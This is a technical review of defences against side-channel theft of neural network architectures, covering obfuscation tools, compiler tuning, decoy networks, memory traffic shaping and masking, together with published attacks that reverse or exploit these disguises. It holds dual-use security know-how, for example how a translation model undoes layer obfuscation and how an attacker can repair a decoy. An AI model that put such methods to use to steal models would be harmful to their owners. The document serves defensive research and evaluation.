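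The secure mode makes one layer imitate another specific layer. A convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14-by-14 image needs the same number of multiplications as one with 128 of each on a 28-by-28 image. With suitable schedules, the two layers produced nearly the same bursts but had pauses of different lengths. Adding about 0.35 milliseconds to every pause in one made the two traces look alike. Disguising eight of the 16 convolutions in VGG-19 this way made them 15.4 per cent slower in total.

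NNReArch's pauses are more useful than random pauses between layers because they don't vary and they help make the false layer convincing. An attacker who cuts them out still has bursts that fit more than one layer.

The evidence that NNReArch stops an attacker is much weaker than the evidence about its overhead. Luo and colleagues counted how many combinations of layer size and schedule an attacker would have to try by brute force, but they did not attack the disguised networks. The balance mode raised the number of combinations for VGG-19 from 62,559 to 169,712, a factor of 2.71. A computer that checked 1,000 combinations a second would need about three minutes instead of one. Each check might take much longer if the attacker had to record a new trace for it, but the attacker could prepare a library of traces in advance on an identical chip.

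The secure mode should be harder to defeat, because a false layer can match the trace just as well as the true one. An attacker who knows that eight of the 16 convolutions are false still faces 12,870 possible combinations. However, two of the false layers in the VGG-19 example produce an output twice as wide as their input, which an ordinary convolution with 3×3 filters doesn't do unless its padding is absurdly wide. An attacker who checked whether the extracted sizes were plausible could pick out these two, so a defender should choose decoy sizes that a real designer might have used.

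Luo and colleagues expect the method to work on other chips, but it would be harder to apply to a GPU. Their accelerator runs at only 100 MHz, and its software controls each pause directly. A GPU runs many blocks of a calculation at once, which may blur the individual bursts that NNReArch rearranges.

### Ordinary compiler tuning as a defence

A compiler may disguise a network somewhat even when it isn't used for that purpose. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that DeepSniffer learns how common software compiles and schedules networks, and suggested that unusual scheduling might defeat it. Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, tested the idea with TVM's tuner, which tries many schedules on the chip and keeps the fastest.

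They compiled four networks for an A100, a data-centre GPU, and ran DeepSniffer on profiler data from each. They scored DeepSniffer's guesses from zero (no resemblance to the true architecture) to one (a perfect match). After 500 tuning trials, the score fell by 39.6 per cent for the image classifier DenseNet121, from 0.168 to 0.101, and by 43.3 per cent for the object detector YoloV4, from 0.222 to 0.126.

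This defence is attractive because it speeds the network up. Tuning for all the networks and settings took 83 GPU-hours, which would cost $166 at $2 an hour. *Compilation as defense* (2025), an account of the same work by Mindgard, a security company involved in it, notes that the owner pays for tuning once per deployment, not for each inference.

DeepSniffer was already failing before the tuning began. Scores of 0.168 and 0.222 mean its predictions bore little resemblance to the real networks, perhaps because the researchers ran the networks in TVM, while DeepSniffer was trained on networks run in other software. It failed on the language model RoBERTa for a separate reason, which is that it could not recognize the operations such models use. The experiment therefore shows that tuning makes a poor attack worse, but offers little evidence about how tuning would affect an attack trained on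 TVM.

Such an attack may be fairly easy to prepare. Li and colleagues got the same schedule from TVM's tuner at every search budget they tried, from 200 trials up. This is consistent with the 2023 result, since the schedule could change a great deal in the early trials and then settle. If it does settle, an attacker with the same chip and compiler can run the tuner and obtain the victim's schedule. Li and colleagues concluded that tuning for speed was too predictable to hide a network, so NeurObfuscator alters the schedules afterwards.

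A defender could make tuning less predictable by recompiling the network with different schedules. Trawicki and colleagues suggest doing so whenever the owner detects an attack. That would not help against ModelSpy, which gives the owner nothing to detect and needs only one recording. Changing schedules at fixed intervals would not require detecting an attack, but an attacker could still train on a wide variety of schedules in advance.

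### Transformers and newer tools

NeurObfuscator and NNReArch were tested on convolutional networks, and NeurObfuscator's tests ran on GPUs from 2019 and 2020. Today's largest networks are transformers, which repeat nearly the same block many times. *Energon* (2025) reports that this repetition produces a staircase-shaped pattern in a GPU's power and temperature readings, much more distinctive than the traces of earlier networks. Its extractors used the pattern to estimate the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are parallel units that relate each word to the others.

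Most of NeurObfuscator's changes would also work on a transformer. For example, a linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs can be split into two layers with 2,048 outputs each. Deepening needs more care because many transformers use the GELU activation function, and applying GELU twice gives a different result from applying it once. The copying layer would therefore have to be added without an activation function after it.

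Hiding the number of blocks adds more run time. If the defender disguises every block in the same way, each block's trace changes shape, but the attacker can still count the blocks. A transformer block adds its results to its input, so a defender could insert a false block whose final weights are zero, and the input would pass through unchanged. In a model with 32 blocks, one false block would add about 3 per cent to the run time, which is more than the overhead allowed for ResNet-18. Making the model appear twice as deep with false blocks would roughly double the run time.

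Recent work on disguising large models has mostly addressed a different threat, in which the attacker copies data from memory or from the device's files. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) protects language models from an attacker who reads a GPU's memory or taps its link to the main processor. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each layer's weights around the memory. In tests with Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 3 models, this had no measurable effect on inference speed. An attacker who copied the memory could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but the same attack failed on protected models as small as 64 megabytes.

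CloakLM would probably do very little against ModelSpy, because the GPU performs the same calculations in the same order and moves the same amount of data wherever the weights are stored. Jain and colleagues do not claim that CloakLM hides the architecture, and they assume in their tests that the attacker already knows it.

*MirageNet* (2026) comes closer to a disguise that could alter a side-channel trace. It adds false filters to convolutions and scrambles the weights that the GPU handles, while a protected part of the computer keeps the information needed to correct the results. It is designed to hide the weights, but the extra filters should also make a layer look larger than it is. How much they would mislead an attacker measuring electromagnetic emissions is unknown.

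*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) presents VeilNN, a tool that protects models stored on phones and other small devices. Its developers compared several disguises on four networks, including an image transformer. Splitting layers into smaller ones changed the network's structure most, and inserting extra layers was among the disguises that changed it least. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that branching gives more protection for its overhead than deepening or skipping, although VeilNN's developers measured changes in the network's structure, not in traces.

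These projects generally do not address side channels. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) excludes hardware side channels from its analysis and leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a defence against attackers who corrupt a model by flipping bits in memory, cites earlier disguises as effective countermeasures to side-channel theft. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes disguising the architecture as particularly effective, though possibly slower than other defences. For side-channel attacks, that confidence is premature if it depends on results like NeurObfuscator's, which came from tests against extractors that had never been trained on a disguised network.

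## How disguised networks were recovered, and when the decoy is worth stealing

A disguise can fail in two ways. An attacker who has the tool that made it may learn to reverse its changes and recover the original architecture, or an attacker may train the decoy itself and get a network as good as the owner's. Researchers published evidence of both problems in 2022, the year after Li and colleagues released NeurObfuscator.

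### Translating the decoy back

Ahmadi and colleagues based their attack, NeuroUnlock, on software that translates between human languages. A translation model learns from pairs of matching sentences. An attacker who has downloaded NeurObfuscator can make matching pairs of networks in the same way:

1. Train an ordinary extractor on random networks (5,000 in this study).
2. Generate more networks (another 2,000) and disguise them.
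3. Run the extractor on the disguised networks, and pair each extracted decoy with its original.
4. Train a translation model to turn the decoys back into the originals.

The model treats each layer as a word that gives the layer's type and sizes. For example, "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" is a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels, filters 3 pixels wide, a step of 1 pixel and a border of 1 pixel. The model reads the whole sequence before translating it, so it can use the surrounding layers as context.

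Suppose the owner of the four-layer example network splits its second convolution by output. The extractor would list a convolution, a pooling layer, two convolutions that each turn 64 channels into 64, a join and a linear layer. Correcting this list takes two edits, so the layer error rate (LER) is 0.5. If the training pairs contain enough such splits, the translation model learns to replace the two half-size convolutions and the join with one convolution from 64 channels to 128, which reduces the LER to zero.

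NeurObfuscator's search starts from random combinations of changes, but it always optimizes for the same goal, so it tends to settle on similar patterns. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this regularity makes its disguises reversible. They tested the translator on 200 random networks for each disguising tool and on standard networks such as VGG-11 and ResNet-20. For comparison, they also designed their own tool, ReDLock, which chooses its changes at random.

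| Networks | Disguise | Mean LER before translation | Mean LER after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | NeurObfuscator | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Standard | NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Random | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Standard | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 |

An LER of 0.20 means one correction for every five layers, close to the 0.14 that ModelSpy achieved on undisguised networks from a metre away. The translator also removed most of the computation that NeurObfuscator had added. The disguised standard networks took 1.37 times as long to run as the originals, and the recovered ones took 1.06 times as long. After training, the recovered VGG-11 was 1.4 per cent less accurate than the original.

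Even before the translation, neither tool reached the LER of about 1 that Ahmadi and colleagues consider safe.

### What the attack assumed

The attacker in this study has the disguising tool, a public training dataset and privileged access to the victim's GPU. That access gave the extractor clean profiler data, but an attacker with that much access might simply copy the model's files instead. ModelSpy doesn't need privileged access, but it would give the translator a much less reliable sequence.

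Ahmadi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker extracts every layer's size correctly, because earlier attacks had been about 98 per cent accurate on sizes. Sizes are some of the best clues to a disguise. Two neighbouring convolutions that each have exactly half the expected number of channels suggest a split, but the clue disappears if the extractor misreads one of them. ModelSpy got nearly a fifth of sizes wrong at five metres, so such errors would be common.

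Real signals could also help the attacker. NeuroUnlock translates a list of layers that omits how long each layer ran and how much power it drew. A model trained directly on power or electromagnetic traces might recognise a false layer because its zeros draw less current. No experiment has established whether this would make up for the noise.

More training examples would probably improve the translator. Ahmadi and colleagues trained it on 1,600 networks, while translation software for human languages often learns from millions of sentence pairs. An attacker could generate far more pairs without running the networks on a GPU, by applying the disguising changes to written descriptions of them and then adding typical extraction errors. Training longer on the same 1,600 networks would help less, because the translator might memorise them. The higher LER on standard networks suggests that the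 translator already had some trouble with designs unlike those in its training set.

All of these networks process images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers and networks for larger images to future work.

### Choosing the changes at random

At every layer, ReDLock has an independent 50% chance of making each of three changes: branching, skipping and deepening. On average, it makes 1.5 changes per layer and leaves one layer in eight unchanged. It produces 20 versions of the network, attacks each with an extractor, and keeps the one with the highest LER.

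The translator was much less successful against ReDLock, but ReDLock roughly doubled the run time because it chooses a version without regard to speed. An owner who could accept that much extra computation could also use it in other ways, such as running a second network as noise.

NeurObfuscator slowed the network by 37 per cent in the same study, far more than the 2 per cent that Li and colleagues reported for ResNet-18. The two figures are compatible because the owner sets the time limit, but the slower disguise also protected less, with an LER of 0.64 instead of 2.44. Small networks may be harder to disguise without a large slowdown, since their layers finish quickly and starting an extra kernel adds proportionally more time. Ahmadi and colleagues also do not list selective fusion among the changes, and leaving it out would have removed one of NeurObfuscator's two most efficient options.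 The owner of a small network therefore can't count on getting the ResNet-18 result with only a 2 per cent slowdown.

The translator still cut the LER on random networks by about a fifth, so Ahmadi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that machine learning cannot learn ReDLock's disguises because they have no pattern. The random choices also hide less than they seem to. For a network with 11 layers, three coin flips per layer give 8¹¹, or about 8.6 billion, possible disguises. But the attacker only needs to recognise the added layers, not work out which disguise the owner used, and a convolution with one-pixel filters and equal numbers of input and output channels is suspicious wherever it appears. A better translator might therefore remove many of ReDLock's changes too.

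### One disguise or many

ReDLock makes its random choices before deployment, and the disguised network runs the same way every time. An attacker cannot predict the disguise but can study it for as long as they like. An owner might respond by sending out a new random disguise with every software update.

That approach works better against other attacks. *ObfusBFA*, the defence against attackers who flip bits in memory, assumes that the attacker knows the method in full but cannot predict its random pattern. Renewing the pattern takes less than a second, while flipping the chosen bits may take dozens of seconds, so the attacker's plan is out of date before they finish.

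An architecture stays the same under every disguise, so each new version gives the attacker another view of it. Suppose a tool flips a coin for three changes at each of VGG-11's 11 layers, giving 33 possible changes. The expected number that appear in all of *n* versions is

33 × (1/2)ⁿ

That is about one change after five versions and 0.03 after ten. An attacker who aligns the versions can discard the layers that don't appear in all of them. Extraction errors would make this harder, and ReDLock's tendency to select confusing versions would change the probabilities, but frequent changes would still help the attacker more than the owner. The owner would probably do better to use one randomly chosen disguise in every copy.

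An attacker can also record the original network from an older copy on a device that never received the disguise. The developers of VeilNN tested a similar risk in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. Two earlier tools partly protected a model on its own device but did not stop attackers from using information exposed on another device.

### Attackers with other information

In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) claim to have broken NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS and several other defences. Their attacker taps the memory of an NPU, a chip designed for neural networks, and observes addresses, data volumes and timing. They describe each defence as adding noise N to a true value X, so the attacker sees X + N. The attacker averages many runs and, if N is a fixed constant, learns it from an insider and subtracts it. In one example, N is a constant 22,400 added to the data volume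 of VGG-16's first layer. The attacker can also rule out unlikely sizes, because a layer's data volume is usually a square number (the image's height times its width) multiplied by a number of channels. They say the attacks took at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

This is weaker evidence against NeurObfuscator than it sounds. Averaging cannot remove a disguise that is the same in every run, and NeurObfuscator changes each network differently, so there is no single constant for an insider to reveal. Shrivastava and Sarangi were also promoting a rival defence and did not report how many layers of a disguised network they recovered. Their leakage measurements are more useful. In their version of NeurObfuscator, memory traffic correlated at 0.96 with the hidden parameters, compared with 0.21 for random data. Large layers still looked large, which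 would help an attacker estimate layer sizes.

An attacker who has the weights can remove many disguises directly. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines thieves who add dummy channels to a stolen network to hide its watermark (an identifying pattern hidden in the weights) from the owner. The paper's tool, CANON, runs sample inputs through the network to find channels that stay at zero, cancel each other out or are scaled copies of one another. It then removes them and adjusts the layers that follow. CANON restored the watermark in every test.

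NeurObfuscator widens layers with copied channels and *ObfuNAS* widens them with channels of zeros, so both leave the kind of redundancy CANON detects. ModelSpy does not reveal weights, so an attacker using it alone could not apply CANON to the victim. But if the weights leak some other way, widening offers little protection.

Software on a phone has a similar weakness. *DynaMO* (2024) extracted sensitive information from disguised models by monitoring the program as it ran. The program has to restore the correct operations before it can compute the right answer, and an attacker who controls the phone can record them at that moment.

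A disguise also doesn't protect against an attacker who can infer the architecture from the network's outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes such an attack on ReLU networks. The attacker guesses how many neurons the first layer has and tries to extract its weights. A wrong guess produces recognisable inconsistencies, so the attacker can correct it and move on to the next layer. Function-preserving changes leave the outputs the same, so they don't mislead the attacker. However, this attack requires the ability to query the network, which ModelSpy does not.

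### A decoy that outperforms the original

An attacker who never recovers the original architecture may still benefit from the disguise. *ObfuNAS* gives an example from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of 423,000 small architectures already trained on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset. The original network was 77.2 per cent accurate. A tool that looked only for a very different architecture could hide it behind a decoy that would be 93.02 per cent accurate once trained. Judged by the LER, this would be a success, although the attacker would get a much better network than the owner's.

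The example is extreme, because an owner would have little reason to protect an architecture that reaches only 77.2 per cent. Every efficient NAS-Bench-101 architecture that *ObfuNAS* later tried to protect reached at least 84.6 per cent. But a decoy can be worth stealing, because disguises mostly add layers, channels and connections, and larger networks often learn better.

The developers therefore looked for decoys that train badly. If *d* is a possible decoy and τ is the most computation that the owner will accept, *ObfuNAS* searches for the solution to

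minimise accuracy(*d*) subject to operations(*d*) < τ

It can enlarge layers as NeurObfuscator does, but it can also make changes meant to interfere with training. It can replace average pooling or a skip connection with a convolution whose weights produce the same output, and an attacker who trains that convolution from scratch has to learn those weights. It can also add a shortcut between two layers and multiply its signal by zero. The shortcut then has no effect on the owner's network, but if an attacker trains with it active, the two layers interfere with each other.

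The table compares decoys from *ObfuNAS* and NeurObfuscator when neither tool had a limit on computation. The developers left out NeurObfuscator's compiler changes. AlphaNet is a family of efficient networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Network | Original accuracy | *ObfuNAS* decoy | Extra computation | NeurObfuscator decoy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, small | 84.61% | 82.65% | 0% | 87.11% | 437% |
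| NAS-Bench-101, medium | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% | 91.73% | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-101, large | 93.67% | 92.94% | 0% | 93.53% | 19% |
| AlphaNet A0 | 77.78% | 77.41% | 31% | 77.96% | 68% |
| AlphaNet A6 | 80.82% | 80.85% | 12% | 81.23% | 39% |

*ObfuNAS* did best on the medium network, where the attacker lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy and the owner had to do 14 per cent more computation. On four networks from another small-image benchmark, the attacker lost 1.0 to 1.4 points and the owner had to do 20 to 50 per cent more computation. Those accuracies are predictions from a statistical model, since nobody had trained the networks.

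*ObfuNAS* barely changed the accuracy of the ImageNet networks. Across eight of them, the decoy's accuracy ranged from 0.37 points below the original's to 0.16 above it. The developers suggest that skip connections, which AlphaNet uses, make larger networks easier to train. Transformers have similar connections, so it may be just as hard to make their decoys inaccurate. The ImageNet decoys also inherited weights from a larger trained network, and an attacker who trained a decoy from scratch might get lower accuracy.

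The comparison is unfair to NeurObfuscator because its two most impressive decoys do more than four times as much computation as the originals, and few owners would deploy a network that slow. With a tight limit on added computation, a decoy would have less room to improve on the original. But an attacker would still gain a useful network from a decoy that was only as good as the original.

### Repairing a bad decoy

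*ObfuNAS* assumes a strong attacker who extracts the decoy perfectly and can train it as well as the owner could. It also assumes that the attacker trains the decoy exactly as extracted. It does not test an attacker who removes suspicious parts or changes how training begins.

A decoy made by adding layers can always match the original, as it does on the owner's machine, so the attacker only has to find suitable weights. An attacker who knows the tool can start each suspicious convolution as a layer that copies its input, as the owner did to disguise the network. For a suspicious shortcut, they can add an adjustable multiplier and start it at zero. Training then begins with a network equivalent to the original, and the additions are used only if they help. This would take one training run and could recover much or all of the lost accuracy.

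The attacker could also remove parts and compare the results. Each NAS-Bench-101 network repeats one small block with at most nine connections, so there are at most 512 ways to remove some of them, and many of those would not leave a working network. *ObfuNAS* added only shortcuts to the small and large networks in the table, so deleting those shortcuts would give the attacker the exact original.

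An attacker with an antenna might even recover the true network by accident, simply by missing the false shortcuts. These shortcuts require almost no computation, and additions were among the operations that ModelSpy identified least reliably.

Poor accuracy can reveal that a recovered architecture is a decoy. An attacker who can query the victim can run the same 10,000 test images through it and through a network trained on the recovered architecture. Random error in each accuracy would be about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of 2.6 points would be obvious, and the attacker would know to look for false layers. A decoy that trains as well as the original would not raise this suspicion, but the attacker could use it in place of the original.

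Another defense replaces the original architecture instead of adding to it. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a method by Xu and colleagues that swaps complicated blocks in a trained network for a few plain convolutions. The owner trains them to imitate the original blocks' outputs, with no noticeable loss of accuracy and usually less computation. An attacker who extracts the new structure would struggle to train it from scratch on a similarly complex task.

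This idea is more promising than adding false connections, because the chip never runs the original blocks and a translator has no added layers to remove. Its weakness is that an attacker who can query the victim can also train by imitation. The attacker would see only the final answers, while the owner could also use the outputs of the blocks inside the network. The method's value depends on how much those extra outputs improve the owner's training.

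### When the extractor spoils the decoy

Ahmadi and colleagues found the opposite of what *ObfuNAS* reports about NeurObfuscator. Their disguised VGG-11 stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy through 30 passes over the training data, no better than guessing among ten classes. This suggests the decoy was worthless even without a special search, though a better training method might have raised its accuracy. The original VGG-11 reached only 70 per cent in the same experiment, while engineers commonly get about 90 per cent from it on CIFAR-10.

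The same group's next tool, *DNN-Alias*, offers another explanation for decoys that fail to train. The tool responds to NeuroUnlock by making a network's layers resemble each other. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) report that an ordinary extractor had an average LER of 1.8 on standard networks protected this way. NeuroUnlock reduced this to 0.9 (the paper's introduction gives 1.1), compared with 0.31 on networks disguised by NeurObfuscator. The paper does not describe retraining NeuroUnlock's translator on DNN-Alias examples, so the translator may have done poorly partly because the disguises were unfamiliar.

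They compared the disguised networks directly with the originals and found an average LER of only 0.1. The disguise had changed very little of the layer sequence, and most of the 1.8 came from extraction errors. When trained, the disguised VGG-11 learned as well as the original, while the extracted version did not learn at all.

An attacker who retrained the extractor on DNN-Alias traces might therefore recover a network that is close to the original and easy to train. To find out whether a decoy is worthless, a defender should train both the network the chip actually runs and the one today's extractor outputs. The defender should also compare the decoy's accuracy with that of a free public network of similar speed, because a decoy that is no more accurate would give the attacker nothing they could not download.

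## Making all layers and all networks look alike

An attacker can average away noise and learn from examples how to reverse a disguise. Neither method would work if every network produced the same trace, because the trace would contain no information about which network was running.

Probability theory makes this argument exact. Suppose an attacker is trying to decide whether a chip runs network A or network B. A recording changes the odds like this:

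odds after = odds before × P(trace | A) ÷ P(trace | B)

P(trace | A) is the probability of getting that recording if the chip runs A. If both networks are equally likely to produce it, the fraction is one and the odds stay the same, however many recordings the attacker collects. The owner could publish the whole defence, because an attacker who trained on defended traces would learn nothing from them. Shrivastava and Sarangi hold defences to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key.

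To look completely alike, all networks would have to run for as long as the slowest one and generate as much power draw and memory traffic as the most demanding one. Practical designs even out only some of these signals, and an attacker can still learn from the rest.

### Hiding values but not structure

Masking, a technique from cryptography, mixes secret data with fresh random numbers in every run. For a linear layer with weights W and input x, the device picks random numbers R and calculates

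Wx = (W − R)x + Rx

The chip might split a weight of 0.4 into −6.7 and 7.1 in one run, and into 2.5 and −2.1 in the next. An attacker who measures the power the chip draws while processing only one part learns nothing about the weight. Real designs use whole numbers that wrap around within a fixed range, so each part is equally likely to take any value. ReLU is harder to mask, because applying it to −6.7 and 7.1 separately gives 0 and 7.1, which add up to 7.1 instead of 0.4. The chip needs special circuits for such steps.

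Breier and colleagues list the overheads of masked designs that other researchers built as custom circuits. One design increased run time by only 3.5 per cent but had an area overhead of 5.9 times. Another had overheads of 64 per cent in area and 5.5 times in energy.

Masking hides very little of the architecture. In the linear layer above, it doubles the number of multiplications. If it doubled them in every layer of the four-layer example network, the second convolution would still require over ten times as much arithmetic as the first, and the layers would still run in the same order.

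Balanced logic has a similar limit. Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as circuitry that switches a fixed number of bits in each operation, so that power use doesn't depend on the data. But a pooling layer still compares values, whereas a convolution multiplies them, and each layer still takes as long as its workload requires.

Some chips also save time by skipping multiplications by zero, which can reveal information about the weights or the input. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) specifies an accelerator with instructions that turn such shortcuts off. Engineers call this constant-time execution, but the time is constant only across different data in the same layer, and a larger layer still takes longer.

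### Balancing the layers of one network

DNN-Alias tries to hide the structure by making a network's layers resemble one another. It uses three of the same changes as NeurObfuscator: branching, skipping and deepening. NeurObfuscator searches for the combination that most confuses a chosen set of extractors, while DNN-Alias searches for one that makes the GPU's kernels more alike. Ahmadi and colleagues measure this with the standard deviation:

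σ = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (N − 1))

Here xᵢ is a measurement of kernel i, such as its run time, x̄ is the average over all kernels, and N is the number of kernels. If a network has four layers that take 1, 2, 2 and 5 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 1.73 milliseconds. Splitting the longest layer into two layers of 2.5 milliseconds each reduces the standard deviation to 0.61 milliseconds, ignoring the time needed to join the results.

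A smaller standard deviation in kernel run times doesn't necessarily make the layers harder to tell apart. Kernels of 2 and 2.5 milliseconds are much closer than kernels of 2 and 5, but an attacker who can time them to within 0.01 milliseconds can separate either pair. To hide the layers, the difference between kernels has to be small compared with the variation from run to run, and a GPU's timing varies little. In ResNet-20, the example that Ahmadi and colleagues show, balancing reduced the standard deviation by 32 per cent, from about 80,300 clock cycles to 54,400, which still leaves large differences for an attacker to use.

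The search may also select networks whose layers don't look alike. It adds the standard deviations for run time and memory traffic, multiplies the sum by the squared gap between the network's run time and its target, and looks for the lowest result. As published, the formula gives zero, the best possible score, to any network that hits its target time exactly, however different its layers are.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested DNN-Alias on 700 random networks on an RTX 2080 Ti, allowing up to 20 per cent extra run time. The layer error rate (LER) ranged from 0.3 to 3.5, with a regression estimate of 1.2, well above the averages for NeurObfuscator and ReDLock. An LER of 0.3 means about one correction for every three layers, so some balanced networks had very little protection.

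On standard networks, raising the budget from 20 to 60 per cent increased the average LER only from 1.7 to 1.96. Ahmadi and colleagues put the overall run time at about 1.4 times the original, which matches the two budgets' average of 40 per cent. Memory writes rose by 40 per cent and reads by 13 per cent, so the researchers consider memory the main obstacle to stronger balancing.

They trained the extractor on 5,000 random networks and do not mention any balanced ones, so the training set apparently included none. The high error rates therefore show that balancing disrupts an extractor trained on ordinary traces, but they are weak evidence that balancing would stop an adaptive attacker.

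Even perfect balancing would only make the layers within one network look alike. An attacker could still count the kernels and time the whole inference, and two balanced networks could look very different.

### Hiding memory addresses

A program that uses oblivious memory reads and rewrites extra data with each request and keeps moving its data to new random places. An attacker watching the memory bus therefore cannot tell whether two requests concern the same item, which is the information DeepSniffer uses to work out how layers connect.

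The extra reads and writes add substantial bandwidth and latency overhead. Hu and colleagues put the overhead at up to ten times the memory bandwidth and consider that impractical for GPUs, whose speed often depends on bandwidth. Ahmadi and colleagues cite GhostRider, a system from 2015, for a latency overhead of about ten times. Both figures come from older designs, and neither was measured on a neural network running on a current GPU.

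Oblivious memory also leaves the amount and timing of traffic exposed. If it turns each request into ten, a layer that made twice as many requests as its neighbour still makes twice as many. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021), Banerjee, Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker could count the bytes an accelerator fetched from memory but could not read the data or addresses. The attacker found every layer boundary in AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 without a false alarm. Boundaries in ResNets were harder to find because some of the layers are very short.

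### Keeping memory traffic constant

SESAME addresses this leak with a traffic shaper, a circuit between the accelerator and its memory. The shaper works in five steps:

1. It divides every transfer into bursts of equal size, padding the last one if necessary.
2. It puts the bursts in a queue.
3. Each time a timer expires, it sends one burst.
4. If the queue is empty, it sends a fake request instead.
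5. If the queue is full, it makes the accelerator wait.

An attacker counting bytes sees a constant flow. Banerjee and colleagues built the design on an FPGA and ran six image classifiers on it. They gave the attacker a list of how long every possible layer takes, to help in guessing where the layer boundaries might fall. To find all 11 boundaries in VGG-16, the attacker had to accept about 9,000 false boundaries for each real one. For the ResNets, the number was more than 10,000. AlexNet, which has only four boundaries, had the weakest protection, with about 32 false boundaries for each real one.

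Hiding the boundaries between layers is essential, because an attacker who knows them can identify most layers from run time alone. When the researchers revealed the boundaries, the attacker identified 83 per cent of the layers across the six networks this way, including every layer in AlexNet and VGG-11. Shaping the traffic did not reduce the attacker's accuracy below this level. A separate leak that revealed the boundaries, such as a dip in power between layers, would undo much of the protection.

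With the flow fixed at 200 megabytes a second, shaping made the networks 14.6 per cent slower on average and 19.3 per cent slower at worst. The complete SESAME design, which also encrypts data and clears secrets from the chip's internal memory, made them up to 35 per cent slower. The shaper used about 2.6 per cent of the FPGA's logic.

Choosing a flow rate means trading delay against fake data. Suppose one layer moves 1 megabyte in 10 milliseconds and the next moves 4 megabytes in 10 milliseconds. A shaper set to 400 megabytes a second would cause no delay, but it would send 3 megabytes of fake data during the first layer. At 200 megabytes a second, it would send only 1 megabyte of fake data, but the second layer would take 20 milliseconds.

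*Obsidian* (2024), by Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, reduces this waste by loading data early. In the example, the accelerator could use the first layer's spare megabyte to fetch part of what the second layer needs. The second layer would then have 3 megabytes left to move, which would take 15 milliseconds instead of 20. The chip needs enough on-chip memory to hold the early data until the second layer starts.

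Obsidian first uses a quick mathematical model to narrow down the possible schedules and then simulates the best ones in detail. The first stage reduced inference time by 20.5 per cent on a cloud accelerator and 8.4 per cent on a small device. The second reduced it by a further 9.1 and 12.2 per cent. These savings are relative to an accelerator that already had shaping and encryption, so they do not show that a protected chip is faster than an unprotected one.

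Tuning the flow rate separately for each network could create a new leak. Obsidian searches for the best rate for a given network, and SESAME lets the software set the rate. If one product runs at 180 megabytes a second and another at 240, the rate identifies the product and gives a rough idea of its workload. An owner who wants several networks to look alike should give them all the same rate, even if some then run more slowly.

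### Compression and equal-sized bins

Shrivastava and Sarangi's defence, NeuroPlug, hides how much data each layer uses. It compresses the data, packs it into bins of equal size (60 kilobytes in their tests), and leaves a random amount of space empty. The chip spends the same time on every bin. It also processes the data in a fixed order designed to avoid repeated reads, since the number of times a chip reads the same input can reveal how many filters a layer has.

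The attacker sees

Y = CX + N

X is the true amount of data, C is the fraction left after compression, and N is the empty space or dummy data. A layer with 800 kilobytes of data that shrinks to a quarter of its size, plus 40 kilobytes of empty space, fills four bins, and so does a layer with 400 kilobytes that shrinks to half. An attacker who knew the average of N could remove it by averaging, but C depends on the data and the secret weights, so the attacker can only estimate it from similar networks.

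Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that an attacker would face about 10⁷⁰ possible versions of VGG-16, compared with 10²⁶ without compression. They also trained the attacker's nine best guesses, which reached 10 to 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as random networks. These results are encouraging, but they assume an attacker who searches through layer sizes using a chosen statistical model. An extractor trained on NeuroPlug's own traces might find patterns that this model leaves out.

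The design still leaks some information. In their measurements, memory traffic shared 0.436 units of information with the hidden parameters, compared with 0.234 for random data and 0.898 for their version of NeurObfuscator. The design also reveals that a network has skip connections, because the chip has to read an earlier layer's output again.

In simulation, NeuroPlug was 15 per cent faster than DNNCloak, an earlier defence. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe its slowdown as minimal relative to an unprotected chip that did not compress its data. Compression alone made the same chip 2.52 times as fast, so an owner who already compresses data would lose more than half of the chip's speed by adding NeuroPlug. The extra circuits would take up about 1.6 square millimetres, or 29 per cent of the area of the comparison accelerator, and draw 130 milliwatts.

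An attack on DNNCloak shows how fake traffic can be detected. DNNCloak reads and rewrites some data only to create false links between layers. The encrypted contents of those addresses stayed the same after each write, while real results would have changed them, so an attacker could identify the fake writes. Designers can prevent this by encrypting the data differently on each write, even when the data has not changed.

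### What an antenna would still pick up

SESAME and NeuroPlug protect against attackers who observe memory traffic and timing. Banerjee and colleagues describe electromagnetic and power leaks as a separate problem, and Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude them. The last column of the table is therefore a prediction based on how each defence works.

| Defence | What it evens out | What an antenna would probably still pick up |
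|---|---|---|
| Masking | The values of weights and data | The order and length of layers |
| DNN-Alias | Part of the difference between kernels | Most of the layer pattern |
| Oblivious memory | Addresses | Changes in the amount of traffic |
| SESAME's shaper | The rate of memory traffic | Changes in arithmetic |
| NeuroPlug | Data volume and time per bin | Changes in arithmetic, and skip connections |

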